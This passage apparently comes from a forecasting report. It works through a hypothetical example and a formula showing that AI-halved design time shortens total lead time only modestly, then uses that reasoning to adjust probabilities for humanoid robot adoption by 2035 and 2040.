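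A hypothetical robot maker needs four years for design, one and a half for certification and two to build a factory. In this example, AI halves the design time and changes nothing else. That saving is far larger than the 13% that AlixPartners expects for cars.

| Stage | Years before | Years after |
|---|---|---|
| Design, including software and prototypes | 4 | 2 |
| Certification | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Factory building | 2 | 2 |
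| Total, if each stage waits for the one before | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Total, if the maker builds the factory during certification | 6 | 4 |

The total falls by 27% if the stages follow one another and by 33% if the last two overlap. Someone who simply halved the whole lead time would have predicted 3.75 years instead of 5.5. When the stages don't overlap, the general formula is

new total = T × (1 − p + p/k)

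Here T is the old total time, p is the share of it spent on the stage that has changed, and k is how many times faster that stage has become. In the example, p is 4/7.5, or 53%, and k is 2. Even if design took no time, certification and the factory would still take three and a half years.

Halving the design time has an even smaller proportional effect on the time to wide use. In Gross and colleagues' study, the median technology took 18 years to reach wide use after market introduction. Adding those 18 years gives a total of 25.5 years before the change and 23.5 after it, a reduction of only 8%. Wide use won't come much more than two years sooner unless something also speeds up the spread.

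For humanoids, which are already on sale, the question is which causes of slow growth have weakened:

| Cause of delay | Adjustment for humanoids |
|---|---|
| Slow redesigns | Shorten the time for new abilities that need only software, but not for new joints or hands |
| Expensive experiments | Shorten the time to test a new task |
| Factories and suppliers | Use six to 12 months for a new Chinese factory, and two years or more for most Western ones |
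| Failures that do damage | Leave unchanged until makers publish failure rates from ordinary work |
| High early prices | Leave unchanged if the forecast starts from current sales growth, which already reflects falling prices |
| Old equipment | Leave unchanged, though it matters little where a humanoid does work that people now do by hand |

The row on prices is there to prevent double counting. Chinese suppliers helped Unitree cut its prices, and the lower prices helped raise its sales. A forecaster who starts from those sales and then adds a bonus for Chinese suppliers counts the suppliers' effect twice.

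Software progress is a better reason to adjust the forecast, because most of today's buyers want humanoids for research or shows, so current sales hardly depend on how well the robots work. The humanoid forecast gives a 20% weight to shipments doubling every year. If a forecaster raises that weight to 35% because of the recent test results, taking ten percentage points from the path with 25% growth and five from the path with 11%, the chance of ten million humanoids at work by the end of 2035 rises from 12% to 18%. The chance by the end of 2040 rises from 40% to 46%, and the median date moves from early 2044 to early 2042.
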